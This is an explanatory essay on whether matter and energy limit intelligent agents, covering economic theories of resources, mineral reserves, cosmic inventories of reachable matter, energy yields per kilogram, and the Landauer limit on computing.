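# Whether matter and energy are limited resources for intelligent agents

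## What it means to call a resource limited

Everything an agent does, whether growing, building, travelling or computing, uses matter and energy. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, such as an animal, a firm, a human society, a machine or a civilisation around another star. Economists have been asking whether agents face a limited supply of matter and energy since at least 1865, when William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's coal would soon cost too much to sustain its industry. Astronomers consider the same question for much larger amounts. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) gives the output of a star like the sun as about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity's power generation as of the order of 10¹³ watts, or one part in forty trillion.

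Some writers conclude from figures like these that resources are limited only by what agents can reach and process. Others think this conclusion gets either the physics or the timescale wrong. A good part of the disagreement comes from the word "limited", which can make at least four separate claims:

1. The total is finite.
2. Agents can reach only part of the total.
3. Agents can process only part of it with the skill they have.
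4. There is less of it than agents want.

Uranium before 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, shows that some of these claims can be true of a resource while others are false. The Earth's uranium was finite. Reach was not a major obstacle, since miners already dug the ore, largely for its radium. Processing was, because nobody knew how to release the energy of the nucleus, so uranium was useless as a fuel. Yet there was no shortage, since glassmakers and potters could buy the small amounts they wanted as a pigment. The discovery led to ways of releasing nuclear energy, which removed the processing limit but also gave people a new reason to want uranium. Within a few years, governments wanted more than the mines delivered, although the amount in the ground had hardly changed.

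Petroleum went through the same change more slowly. Bradley's *Resourceship* (2007), a history of economic thought about minerals, quotes the economist Murray Rothbard as saying that underground oil was "totally valueless to man" before cars and modern machinery. People then began to want oil before they had explored much for it. Friedrich Hayek, whom Bradley also quotes, pointed out that in the first decades of the car and the aeroplane, the known oil would have lasted only ten years at the rate of use of the time.

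An accessible resource is matter or energy that an agent could reach and control, whether or not the agent can yet process it. Under this definition, uranium was an accessible resource in 1930, although no one could yet use it to produce nuclear power.

### Stocks, flows and usable energy

A stock is an amount that agents can use up, such as the deuterium (heavy hydrogen, a fusion fuel) in the sea. A flow is a rate of supply, such as sunlight. How much sunlight agents collect today doesn't affect how much arrives tomorrow. A limited stock limits the total energy agents can collect, measured in joules, while a limited flow limits how fast they can collect it, measured in watts. The sun is limited in both ways. It emits roughly 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime of about ten billion years, but an agent that relies on sunlight can collect that energy only as fast as the sun emits it.

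Energy needs a further distinction, because nothing uses it up. Physical law conserves it. What agents use up is its capacity to do work, which physicists call free energy or exergy and which goes here by the name of usable energy. Wright and colleagues define it as the work that an agent can extract from a source when it operates at a given temperature. For heat the textbook rule is

W ≤ Q (1 − T₀/T),

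where Q is the heat drawn from a source at temperature T, T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, both in kelvin, and W is the work. With surroundings at 300 K, about room temperature, heat at the temperature of the sun's surface (5,800 K) can in principle yield 95 per cent of its energy as work. Heat at 310 K can yield 3 per cent, and heat at 300 K nothing at all. This is why the warmth of the oceans, though enormous, cannot by itself drive a ship.

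The energy an agent uses ends up as waste heat, which the agent has to radiate away. Getting rid of this heat can become a limit even where fuel is plentiful. Wright and colleagues note that humanity's energy supply doubled in the thirty years before they wrote. If it kept doubling at that rate, in another 400 years it would equal all the sunlight striking the Earth. They estimate that if this energy came from non-solar sources, the planet would warm by about 50 K and become essentially uninhabitable.

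The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, is the usual way to rank civilisations by power use. His Type I civilisation used about as much power as humanity did at the time, 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of a star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Type III civilisation uses that of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Later writers mostly redefine Type I as being able to use all the energy available on a planet, which humanity cannot yet do. Carl Sagan made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. At 10¹³ watts, K is 0.7, and each whole step in K means ten billion times more power. The scale ranks only flows, so two civilisations with the same K may have very different stocks and may get very different amounts done with each joule.

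### Reserves, resources and what is in the crust

Geologists keep the different quantities of a mineral apart by definition. The scheme that USGS (2026), the US Geological Survey, prints with its annual mineral statistics sorts deposits by two criteria: how sure geologists are that the material exists, and whether anyone could extract it at a profit. From the narrowest category to the widest, it runs roughly as follows:

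- Reserves are the part of a known deposit that a producer could extract at a profit at the time of the estimate.
- The reserve base is the larger body of well-surveyed material from which geologists estimate reserves. It includes some ore that would pay only if prices or methods improved.
- Resources take in every concentration from which extraction is feasible now or might become so, including deposits that nobody has yet found.
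- "Other occurrences" are materials too poor to count even as potentially economic.

Crustal abundance is wider than all of these categories. It is the total amount of an element in the Earth's crust, most of it scattered thinly through ordinary rock. Only crustal abundance shows whether the total is finite. Reserves depend on reach, skill and wants, since a new drill, a better smelter or a higher price can each move ore into the category. A change in the law can do the same, because the scheme has a separate label for deposits that regulations put off limits.

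Reserve estimates can greatly understate how much of a metal is left to mine. In 1970 geologists put world copper reserves at about 280 million tons. Mines have since produced about 712 million tons, two and a half times as much, and the reserve estimate for 2024 is 980 million. The 1970 estimate of all copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, was also too low. It was 1.6 billion tons, but the copper mined since then plus the copper now in reserve comes to nearly 1.7 billion. USGS compares reserves to a working inventory. Drilling costs money, so mining companies drill only as far ahead as their business requires.

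The figures are less precise than they look. The agency compiles what governments, companies and journals publish rather than measuring deposits, and it repeats some national estimates for years because nothing newer is available. The errors would have to be very large to reverse the trend in copper. But that trend is in the inventory, and the amount of copper in the crust did not increase.

### The argument for abundance

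With these terms in hand, the case that existing matter and energy do not limit agents can be set out in four lines:

1. Matter holds far more energy than any known agent draws from it.
2. Present methods of processing matter are far from the limits that physics sets at the scale of atoms.
3. Living things use almost none of the matter available.
4. So access and processing set the limit on what agents can do, and the amount in existence does not.

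Each claim needs different evidence. Astronomical inventories and the energy yields of combustion, fusion and annihilation test the claim about energy in matter. We can test the claim about processing by comparing real computers, smelters and factories with their thermodynamic floors, the least energy that physical law allows for a given process. Measurements of biomass and photosynthesis test the claim about living things, as do searches for civilisations that use whole stars, since other civilisations may already be using matter that looks idle from Earth. For the conclusion, records of prices and reserves show which limit has mattered in practice, engineering studies show how fast agents could widen their access, and models of growth show how long the surplus would last. Theories of competition bear on whether agents would stop fighting over resources once they had plenty.

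Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without further assumptions. One is that matter sits idle because agents lack the skill to use it. Wright and colleagues give a case where this holds. Over most of the Earth's surface, life runs short of fresh water, phosphorus and nitrogen long before it runs short of sunlight, and people have shown with irrigation and fertiliser that an agent can move them to where the light falls. The assumption fails for a galaxy that cosmic expansion is carrying out of range for good, because no skill would help there.

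The argument also depends on how much the agent grows. If the supply is ten thousand times what an agent now uses, about thirteen doublings in use will exhaust it. Access and processing may therefore limit the agent at its present size, but the supply itself may become the limit if the agent keeps growing.

### Who has held it

The economist Erich Zimmermann (1888–1961) gave the argument its economic form in *World Resources and Industries* (1933, revised 1951). He defined a resource as the function a substance performs for somebody who wants something, rather than as the substance itself, so the Earth's coal, ore and waterfalls were not resources until people arrived. Writers often quote him as saying "Resources are not, they become". In the 1951 passage that Bradley reproduces, Zimmermann describes a dispute between a static school, which insists that "resources are", and his own dynamic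 school, which insists that "resources become". He offers electricity, oil and nuclear energy as proof that the dynamic school is right. The idea applies to any agent, human or not, because an agent's resources vary with its wants and abilities. Zimmermann did not deny that matter is finite. He granted that conservation of matter and energy is basic to the physicist, but held that the economist cares more about how much of the supply is available.

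Zimmermann was also less optimistic than the slogan suggests. Resources for the Future's *The Rougher the Country* (1960) opens with his description of resources as "living phenomena, expanding and contracting", and he thought that war and civil strife shrink them. He worried about oil in particular. Political Capitalism's *Capitalism at Work* quotes his view that the profit motive cannot secure conservation, and describes his last book (1957), which defended public regulation of oilfields. Under American law at the time, several owners could draw on one underground pool and each kept whatever he pumped first, so they all pumped as fast as they could. Political Capitalism finds his worry hard to square with his theory, and asks how anyone who believes that resources become could know that oil was being used too quickly. The two views are compatible because a stock can shrink faster than people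 learn to replace it, and Zimmermann's definition does not specify which will happen faster.

Bradley credits the American economist Julian Simon with showing statistically that mineral prices had not behaved differently from the prices of goods that factories can reproduce. Simon called human ingenuity the ultimate resource. Zimmermann had given human wisdom much the same title thirty years earlier, and Bradley complains that Simon scarcely acknowledged him. The geologist McKelvey similarly argued in *Resources, Population Growth, and Level of Living* that a society's wealth depends on its use of raw materials, energy "and especially ingenuity".

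The physicist David Deutsch (2005) applied the claim to an extreme case in *Chemical scum that dream of distant quasars*, a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. He was arguing against the picture of the Earth as a spaceship, the one well-stocked place in a hostile universe. He reasoned that to create knowledge without end, agents need matter to make computers from, energy to build them, and evidence to test their ideas against. He then picked the place where all of these are scarcest, a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system. It still holds a million tons of matter, in the form of hydrogen. Colonists could fuse the hydrogen into heavier elements to get both power and material for a space station, and a telescope would show them galaxies on every side. No law of physics forbids this, so Deutsch concluded that the limiting factor there, as on Earth, is "not resources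 but knowledge".

The example shows that a million tons would be enough for a colony of scientists, but not what it would take to collect atoms scattered over billions of kilometres, or what the colonists would live on in the meantime. They might know exactly what to do and still run out of usable energy before they had finished. A million tons is also a small stock, so a growing colony would soon need the next cube. None of this makes the plan impossible, but reaching the matter would still use up resources even once the colonists knew how to do it. Deutsch says that people will survive only if they create the relevant knowledge in time, and that they may fail to. His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* continues the theme. According to Maden (2022), Deutsch attacks in it the belief that humanity's place in the universe is typical and insignificant.

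Wright and colleagues, who wrote to justify an infrared search for the waste heat of other civilisations, argue instead that energy is the limiting resource. They define life as matter that processes resources and energy to make more of itself, and intelligent life as life that can overcome local shortages by applying energy. For example, a whale uses energy to hunt, while a barnacle on it takes the food that drifts past, and people use energy to desalinate seawater. Wright and colleagues argue that a species that can travel in space has enough of this ability to overcome every practical resource limit "except that of energy". In the extreme, it would use all the free energy within its reach and could do more only by using energy more efficiently or reaching another star.

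Their conclusion depends largely on how they define intelligence. A species that stalled for lack of phosphorus would count as less intelligent under this definition, so it could never serve as a counterexample. Wright and colleagues concede that the definition is loose enough that a grove of trees spreading over a hillside might qualify as intelligent, and they say that they only want to mark out the kind of life their search could detect. Their disagreement with Deutsch depends on whether knowledge can keep raising what an agent gets out of a joule, without end. If it can, then knowledge is the limit, as he says. But if physics sets a minimum on the energy that useful work requires, even an agent that has learned everything will run into the limit that Wright and colleagues name.

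### The opposing view

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that economies live by turning concentrated, usable matter and energy into dispersed waste, and that no invention reverses this overall. His student Herman Daly concluded that an economy inside a finite biosphere should limit its throughput, the matter and energy passing through it, to what the biosphere can supply and absorb indefinitely. Kenneth Boulding had already said in 1966, in the address that set out the "spaceship Earth" view in economics, that lower throughput is a gain. On the blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy argues against relying on ingenuity. He says that people confuse their own institutions, which they can redesign, with the physical world, which they cannot, and that they treat hard limits as engineering problems because those limits seemed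 remote for a century. These critics claim that agents on Earth will meet the Earth's limits first, however large the universe is, and that skill may arrive too late or may not help. Murphy also doubts that the Earth has the resources to put a large human presence into space, and he describes space as staggeringly poor in resources, whereas Deutsch finds enough for a colony in the emptiest part of it.

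## How much matter and energy exists, how much can be reached, and what a kilogram can yield

Deutsch and Murphy disagree partly because of the difference between amount and density. Space holds vastly more matter and energy than the Earth does, but most of it is far away, thinly scattered, or both. The table below starts with the amounts. The figure for human energy use comes from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), and the figures for galaxies come from *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) by the philosopher Toby Ord. The masses are standard astronomical values. The reachable universe is the region that an agent setting out now could still reach.

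| Quantity | Kind | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | flow | 2.0 × 10¹³ W | 633 exajoules a year |
| Sunlight striking the Earth | flow | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 8,600 times human use |
| Output of the sun | flow | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.2 billion times the sunlight striking the Earth |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | flow | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 100 billion times the sun's output |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | flow | 4 × 10⁴⁶ W | a billion times the Milky Way's |
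| Asteroid belt | stock | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 3 per cent of the moon |
| Earth | stock | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 2,500 times the asteroid belt |
| All eight planets | stock | 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg | 450 Earths |
| Sun | stock | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | 750 times the eight planets |

An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, so 633 exajoules a year is an average of 20 trillion watts. The annual figures that Nachtrieb and Smith list for coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to only 450 exajoules, so either their total includes other sources or one of the entries is too low. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because the differences between the rows are much larger.

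### The Earth's share of the sun

The Earth's share of sunlight follows from geometry. The sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it covers a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,370 km / 299 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. Even this sliver comes to about 5.5 million exajoules a year. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect some 30 per cent of it straight back into space, which leaves about 6,000 times what people use. The other planets catch a little of the remaining sunlight, and nearly all of it leaves the solar system without hitting anything.

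Matter is just as unevenly distributed. The sun has more than 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, and Jupiter and Saturn, which consist mostly of hydrogen and helium, have over 90 per cent of the rest. The asteroid belt has far less mass than either planet, but a body's mass is a poor guide to how much of it an agent can reach. The deepest hole ever drilled, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, goes down about 12 kilometres, a fifth of one per cent of the way to the centre of the Earth. An agent could take a small asteroid apart completely, and the whole belt has about a tenth of the mass of the Earth's crust.

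An agent that wanted as much matter as possible would eventually have to consider taking the sun apart too. Some uses of matter don't require burning it. For instance, the physicist Seth Lloyd's limit on computing speed is proportional to a computer's total energy, most of which is in its mass. Lifting a kilogram from the sun's surface out of the sun's gravity takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases over 3,000 times as much, so the sun contains far more fuel than it would take to remove all its matter.

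The difficulty in dispersing the whole sun is supplying the energy fast enough. It would take roughly as much energy as the sun now emits in 30 million years, so an agent that wanted to finish in 10,000 years would have to work at about 3,000 times the sun's current power output throughout and get rid of the waste heat. How the agent would lift the material off the sun is an open question.

One argument for using the sun's matter soon is that an agent could later turn machines made from it into something else, but could not recover light the sun had already emitted. How much an agent loses by waiting depends on what it can do with matter. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star turns about 0.07 per cent of its mass into radiation over its lifetime. That loss is trivial for an agent that wants mass for building, but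 it is about a tenth of the fuel for an agent whose only large source of energy is fusion.

### Where ordinary matter is

Ordinary matter, most of which lies outside stars, makes up around 5 per cent of the matter and energy in the universe. Cosmologists call it baryonic, after the baryons (protons and neutrons) that make up nearly all its mass. They know the total fairly well because the number of baryons affected both the mix of light elements that formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang and the pattern of ripples in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Both give about the same answer. The other 95 per cent is dark matter, which has been detected only through its gravity, and dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of space.

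For a long time, astronomers could not find most of the baryons. *The baryon census and the mass-density of stars, neutral gas* (Dev, Driver and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 inventory that accounted for only about a tenth of them. Its compilers assumed that the other 90 per cent was in warm gas between the galaxies, which is so thin that it hardly emits or absorbs light.

Fast radio bursts gave astronomers a way to weigh this gas. A burst is a flash of radio waves, usually lasting milliseconds, from another galaxy. Free electrons along its path slow the lower frequencies slightly more than the higher ones, so the burst arrives smeared out in time. The amount of smearing, called the dispersion measure (DM), gives the number of electrons between the source and the telescope. It has four parts:

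DM = DM(Milky Way) + DM(gas between galaxies) + DM(halos on the way) + DM(host galaxy)

If astronomers can also identify the burst's host galaxy, they can measure its redshift z, the proportion by which cosmic expansion has stretched its light, and work out its distance. For redshifts up to about 1, the gas between galaxies and in halos along the way contributes about 1,085 × z × f on average, in the usual units, where f is the fraction of all baryons in thin, ionised gas. A halo is the cloud of dark matter and gas that surrounds a galaxy or a group of galaxies. *A census of baryons in the Universe from localized fast radio bursts* (2020) established the relation with only five bursts.

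In *A gas-rich cosmic web revealed by the partitioning of the missing baryons*, Connor, Ravi and colleagues (2024) used many more bursts: 39 that a new radio telescope in California had detected and 30 that others had already traced to their galaxies. From the average smearing, they found that f is 94 per cent, give or take 5.

Connor and colleagues also worked out where the gas is. Every burst beyond a redshift of 0.1 showed substantial smearing for its distance, so the gas must fill much of the space between halos. If most of it sat in halos, a typical burst would miss nearly all of them and arrive with little smearing, while a few would pass through one and arrive with a lot. The team puts 76 per cent of baryons outside halos, give or take about 10 percentage points. From other observations, they estimate that hot gas in groups and clusters of galaxies accounts for about 9 per cent of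 baryons, and cold gas inside galaxies for about 1 per cent.

The 76 per cent figure depends on a single computer simulation of how gas and galaxies form, which Connor and colleagues used to infer from the smearing where the gas is. They widened their error margins by 30 per cent to allow for this. The 94 per cent figure is safer because it comes from a separate calculation that doesn't require knowing where the gas is.

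The total mass of stars is hard to measure because most of it is in small, dim stars that telescopes miss in distant galaxies. Estimates of the share of baryons in stars range from 4 to 14 per cent, depending on how many of these small stars astronomers assume. Connor and colleagues prefer 4 to 7 per cent. The radio bursts support this range because they measure the baryons in gas, which can't also be in stars. This limits the share in stars to at most 9 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence.

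Two surveys of galaxies give similar results using other methods. Dev and colleagues estimated how much stellar mass, neutral gas and hot gas halos of each size contain, then multiplied by the number of halos of that size. Their densities correspond to about 4.6 per cent of baryons in stars, 1.6 per cent in neutral gas and 6 per cent in hot gas. The hot gas figure could be as high as 10 per cent, because they had to extrapolate to halos whose X-rays are too faint to detect.

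D'Silva, Driver and colleagues (2026), in *The Contribution of Stars, Dust, Neutral Gas and Supermassive Black Holes*, modelled the light of about 800,000 galaxies. They found that stars, dust, neutral gas and giant black holes within the visible parts of galaxies make up about 5 per cent of ordinary matter (baryons), up from 1 per cent some 12 billion years ago. They inferred the amount of gas from the dust, a method that misses gas further out, and their figure is about a fifth of what radio surveys find. Multiplying it by five would raise the total by only one or two percentage points.

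So a civilisation that used every star and planet in a galaxy would still leave most of the ordinary matter untouched, though it might not be able to use the rest. Averaged over the whole universe, ordinary matter amounts to about one proton for every four cubic metres. To collect a kilogram at that density, an agent would have to gather all the matter in a cube 1.3 million kilometres on a side, which is larger in volume than the sun.

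### What cosmic expansion puts out of reach

Distance is a stricter limit than density. Most of the galaxies that telescopes can see are already beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth now, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding and the expansion is accelerating. The Milky Way and some fifty neighbours in the Local Group will stay within reach because gravity holds them together.

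The effect on a traveller can be worked out with a quantity called the scale factor, a(t), which gives the size of cosmic distances at time t relative to today. When distances have doubled, a is 2, and a light-year of travel gets a ray of light only half as far across today's map of the galaxies. The total distance it can ever cover on that map is

r = c ∫ dt / a(t), from now into the endless future,

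where c is the speed of light. In a universe whose expansion kept slowing down, this sum could grow without limit, and light would eventually get everywhere. In the standard model of cosmology, distances will end up doubling every 12 billion years. Each of those periods then adds only half as much to the journey as the one before, and the sum is finite. Pure doubling at that rate would give 12 / ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years. Ord calculates 16.5 billion for a signal leaving now. His figure is a little lower because the universe is still expanding at slightly more than its final rate.

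Telescopes can in principle detect matter that is now as far as 46.4 billion light-years away, because its light set out when everything was much closer together. Less than 5 per cent of that volume is reachable. Ord estimates that the reachable part contains about 20 billion of some 400 billion galaxies. He also points out that some galaxies receding faster than light can be reached, contrary to common belief. Galaxies recede at the speed of light at a distance of 14.4 billion light-years, which is inside the reachable region.

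The reachable region is shrinking by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the total. Ord points out that a year's delay is worth it if it makes the spacecraft faster, or the venture more likely to succeed, by even one part in five billion. A delay of a billion years, however, would lose about 20 per cent, and after 150 billion years only the Local Group would be left.

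An agent's speed affects how much it can reach far more than an early start does, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance it can travel. At a steady 10 per cent of the speed of light, it could reach a thousandth of the volume that light can. A coasting craft would reach even less, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. At speeds much below 0.2 per cent of the speed of light, it may never escape the Milky Way.

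*Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, examines whether such journeys are feasible. Sandberg and colleagues summarise the result: a civilisation with self-copying machines could use the resources of one solar system to send probes to practically every solar system in a large part of the visible universe. This would take aeons, but each new foothold would need few resources. Sandberg and colleagues also estimate how much matter lies within range at three launch speeds. The first column is for a civilisation that stays inside one supercluster, a region about 100 megaparsecs (330 million light-years) in size. All figures are in kilograms.

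| Material | One supercluster | 50% of light speed | 80% of light speed | 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets and other condensed matter | 3.9 × 10⁴² | 7.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Stars, living and dead | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Black holes | 8.3 × 10⁴³ | 1.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁴⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Gas within galaxies | 8.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁴⁹ |
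| Gas between galaxies | 4.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁴⁹ | 5.9 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁵¹ |
| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁵¹ | 1.9 × 10⁵² |

Going from half the speed of light to 99 per cent of it multiplies the total by 36. But the material that people know how to build with, in the top row, is less than one part in 80,000 of the total at any speed. About 85 per cent of the total is dark matter, and the writers disagree about whether to count it as a resource. Sandberg and colleagues think it might serve as fuel if its particles destroy one another when they meet. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, assumes that nearly all of it will remain beyond anyone's control for ever. Ord says only that nobody has much idea how to interact with it usefully. Sandberg and colleagues consider dark energy unusable in principle, while Ord notes that it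 would dwarf everything else if anyone found a way to use it, because its total grows as space expands.

An agent that wants results or materials back from a distant galaxy can go only half as far as one that doesn't, which leaves about 2 billion galaxies. Bringing back matter takes more energy, because something has to push it against the expansion of the universe. Sandberg and colleagues use the relativistic rocket equation to estimate how much would arrive. They assume a perfect engine that throws part of the cargo backwards at the speed of light, and travellers who must reach a galaxy before they can send anything back. Only 7.7 per cent of the reachable mass would arrive, which is about 2,700 times the mass of a supercluster. If the engines could not run on thin gas or dark matter, the yield would fall by a further factor of about a hundred.

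All of these limits depend on dark energy behaving as the standard model says. Measurements put the ratio of its pressure to its energy density within about 10 per cent of −1, the value for a constant dark energy. Ord explains that any value between −1 and −1/3 would make the expansion accelerate and leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach. Outside that range, the limits would be completely different. They also assume that no other civilisation has reached these galaxies first.

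### Energy per kilogram

How much energy an agent can get from all this matter depends on the process it uses. By Einstein's E = mc², the maximum is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram of any material. The next table shows how close different processes come to that maximum and how much fuel each would need to supply the world's present energy use for a year.

| Process | Joules per kilogram of fuel | Share of the ceiling | Fuel for a year of world energy use |
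|---|---|---|---|
| Burning coal | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 0.00000003% | 23 billion tonnes |
| Fission of natural uranium in present reactors | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.0006% | 1.2 million tonnes |
| Complete fission of uranium-235 | 8.2 × 10¹³ | 0.09% | 7,700 tonnes |
| Fusion of deuterium | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4% | 1,800 tonnes |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7% | 1,000 tonnes |
| Accretion onto a black hole that does not spin | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.7% | 120 tonnes |
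| Complete conversion of mass | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ | 100% | 7 tonnes |

The figures for coal, natural uranium and deuterium follow from resource estimates that Nachtrieb and Smith compiled. For the last row, dividing 6.33 × 10²⁰ joules by 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram gives about 7,000 kilograms, or 7 tonnes. Turning hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of the mass as energy, so producing the same energy takes about 140 times as much mass, or 1,000 tonnes.

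Burning releases so little energy because it only rearranges atoms' outer electrons. Fission and fusion rearrange the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger. The table's figure for coal would be even lower if it included the mass of the oxygen, since each kilogram of coal needs over two kilograms of oxygen to burn. On Earth the air supplies that oxygen, but an agent that found carbon on an asteroid would have to bring or make its own.

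Accretion releases energy through gravity. Matter spiralling towards a black hole forms a disc, which friction heats so that it shines before the matter falls in. Ord gives the 5.7 per cent yield in the table, and a black hole spinning as fast as possible could in theory yield up to 42 per cent. Accretion already happens on a large scale at the centres of galaxies. Astronomers commonly assume a yield of about 10 per cent when they use the light from distant galaxies to estimate how much matter the central black holes have absorbed, and D'Silva and colleagues make the same assumption.

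These figures strongly support the first premise of the argument for abundance, that matter holds far more energy than any known agent draws from it. They also mean that uncollected starlight is a major loss only for an agent that has no other source of energy. An agent that can get energy by feeding matter to black holes loses little by missing starlight, because stars radiate less than a thousandth of their mass.

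### What stands between a kilogram and its energy

Nuclei repel each other electrically, so fusing them takes extreme heat. The reaction that powers the sun is slow even at the core's temperature of 15 million kelvin. An average proton there takes billions of years to fuse, and a cubic metre of the core produces less than 300 watts. The sun is bright only because it is so big. No machine could get useful power from this reaction in ordinary hydrogen.

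Engineers therefore work with heavier forms of hydrogen, mainly deuterium and tritium, which fuse far more readily but need temperatures of over 100 million kelvin. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. The reaction released 3.15 megajoules and the lasers delivered 2.05, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

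On Earth, the restriction to heavy hydrogen matters little. Nachtrieb and Smith put the deuterium in seawater at 33 grams per cubic metre, which could yield as much energy as 400 tonnes of coal. The oceans hold enough for 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, though growth would shorten that enormously. Tritium barely occurs in nature, so reactors would have to make it from lithium. The restriction matters more in intergalactic space, where only about one hydrogen atom in 40,000 is deuterium. Deutsch's million tons of intergalactic gas would contain about 40 tonnes of deuterium, enough to run present human civilisation for about a week. That might supply a small colony for a long time, but to get the rest of the energy the colonists would have to fuse ordinary hydrogen, which so far only stars can do at a useful rate.

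Fission and fusion rearrange protons and neutrons without changing their total number, so most of the energy stays in the particles themselves. Even turning hydrogen all the way into iron, after which fusion releases no more energy, converts only about 0.9 per cent of the mass into energy. Releasing the remaining 99 per cent would require a way to destroy protons, which do not seem to decay on their own. Physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, which means that the average lifetime of a proton must exceed about 10³⁴ years.

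Antimatter would release the full energy in matter's mass, since a particle and its antiparticle turn entirely into other particles and radiation when they meet. But there are no known deposits of antimatter, so an agent would have to make it, which takes at least as much energy as it later gives back. In practice it takes vastly more, and laboratories have made only billionths of a gram. Antimatter could therefore store energy very compactly, perhaps for a spacecraft, but it is not a source of energy.

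Black holes offer the only route in known physics to converting matter completely into energy without antimatter, and the nearest known one is about 1,500 light-years away. Olson considers making small ones instead. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, a black hole gives off radiation, and the smaller it is, the more it emits. An agent could feed matter to a microscopic black hole and collect the energy that comes out. But a black hole that emitted as much power as humanity uses would weigh millions of tonnes or more and yet be smaller than a proton, so the agent would have to force matter into that tiny target against intense outgoing radiation. No one has observed Hawking radiation. Olson calls his estimates of how fast and how completely civilisations could burn matter "effectively pure guesses at this stage".

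Collecting the matter also takes energy. If an agent travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light used a magnetic field to scoop up ionised gas between the galaxies, bringing each kilogram up to the speed of the craft would take about 4.5 × 10¹² joules, or 0.7 per cent of what fusing it would yield. The agent could therefore gain energy overall, at least before counting friction and the power for the magnets. The size of the scoop is the bigger problem. To gather one kilogram a second at the average density of the universe, its mouth would have to be about 32 million kilometres across, more than twenty times the width of the sun. Fusing gas at that rate would supply more than thirty times the power humans use now. The census of baryons does not indicate whether collecting the gas is practical. Ord thinks it may be too thin ever to use, while Olson assumes that a significant fraction of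 it will eventually be collected.

### What an inventory can and cannot show

An inventory can show that the matter and energy within reach are finite and set an upper limit on them, but how much a civilisation can use also depends on what it can do. Suppose a civilisation launches probes at half the speed of light, lets them coast, and can use only starlight. Even if it captured all the light that the stars within its range could emit over their lifetimes, it would get about 3 × 10⁶² joules. A civilisation that launched its probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light and could convert all the ordinary matter within its range completely into energy would get about 3 × 10⁶⁸ joules, a million times as much, based on the same inventory.

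A total in kilograms or joules also does not show what a particular agent will run short of. Ordinary matter is about 98 per cent hydrogen and helium by mass. An agent that needs phosphorus, as all known life does, could get very little of it from most of the matter in these tables unless it could make heavy elements by fusion.

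## How far computing is from its physical limits

Computing is a good first test of the claim that agents process matter far less efficiently than physics allows, because physicists know the minimum energy for one of its basic steps. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature T turns at least kT ln 2 of usable energy into heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is

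1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At that price, one joule would pay for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

### Why erasing has a cost

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy cannot fall on average. The entropy of a system with several equally likely states is k times the natural logarithm of the number of states, so a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting the bit to 0, whatever it was before, leaves one possible state and no entropy. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

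Only operations that lose information must dissipate this minimum energy. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed, incorrectly, that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, since the input can always be worked out from the output. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. AND therefore loses information and must dissipate a minimum amount of energy.

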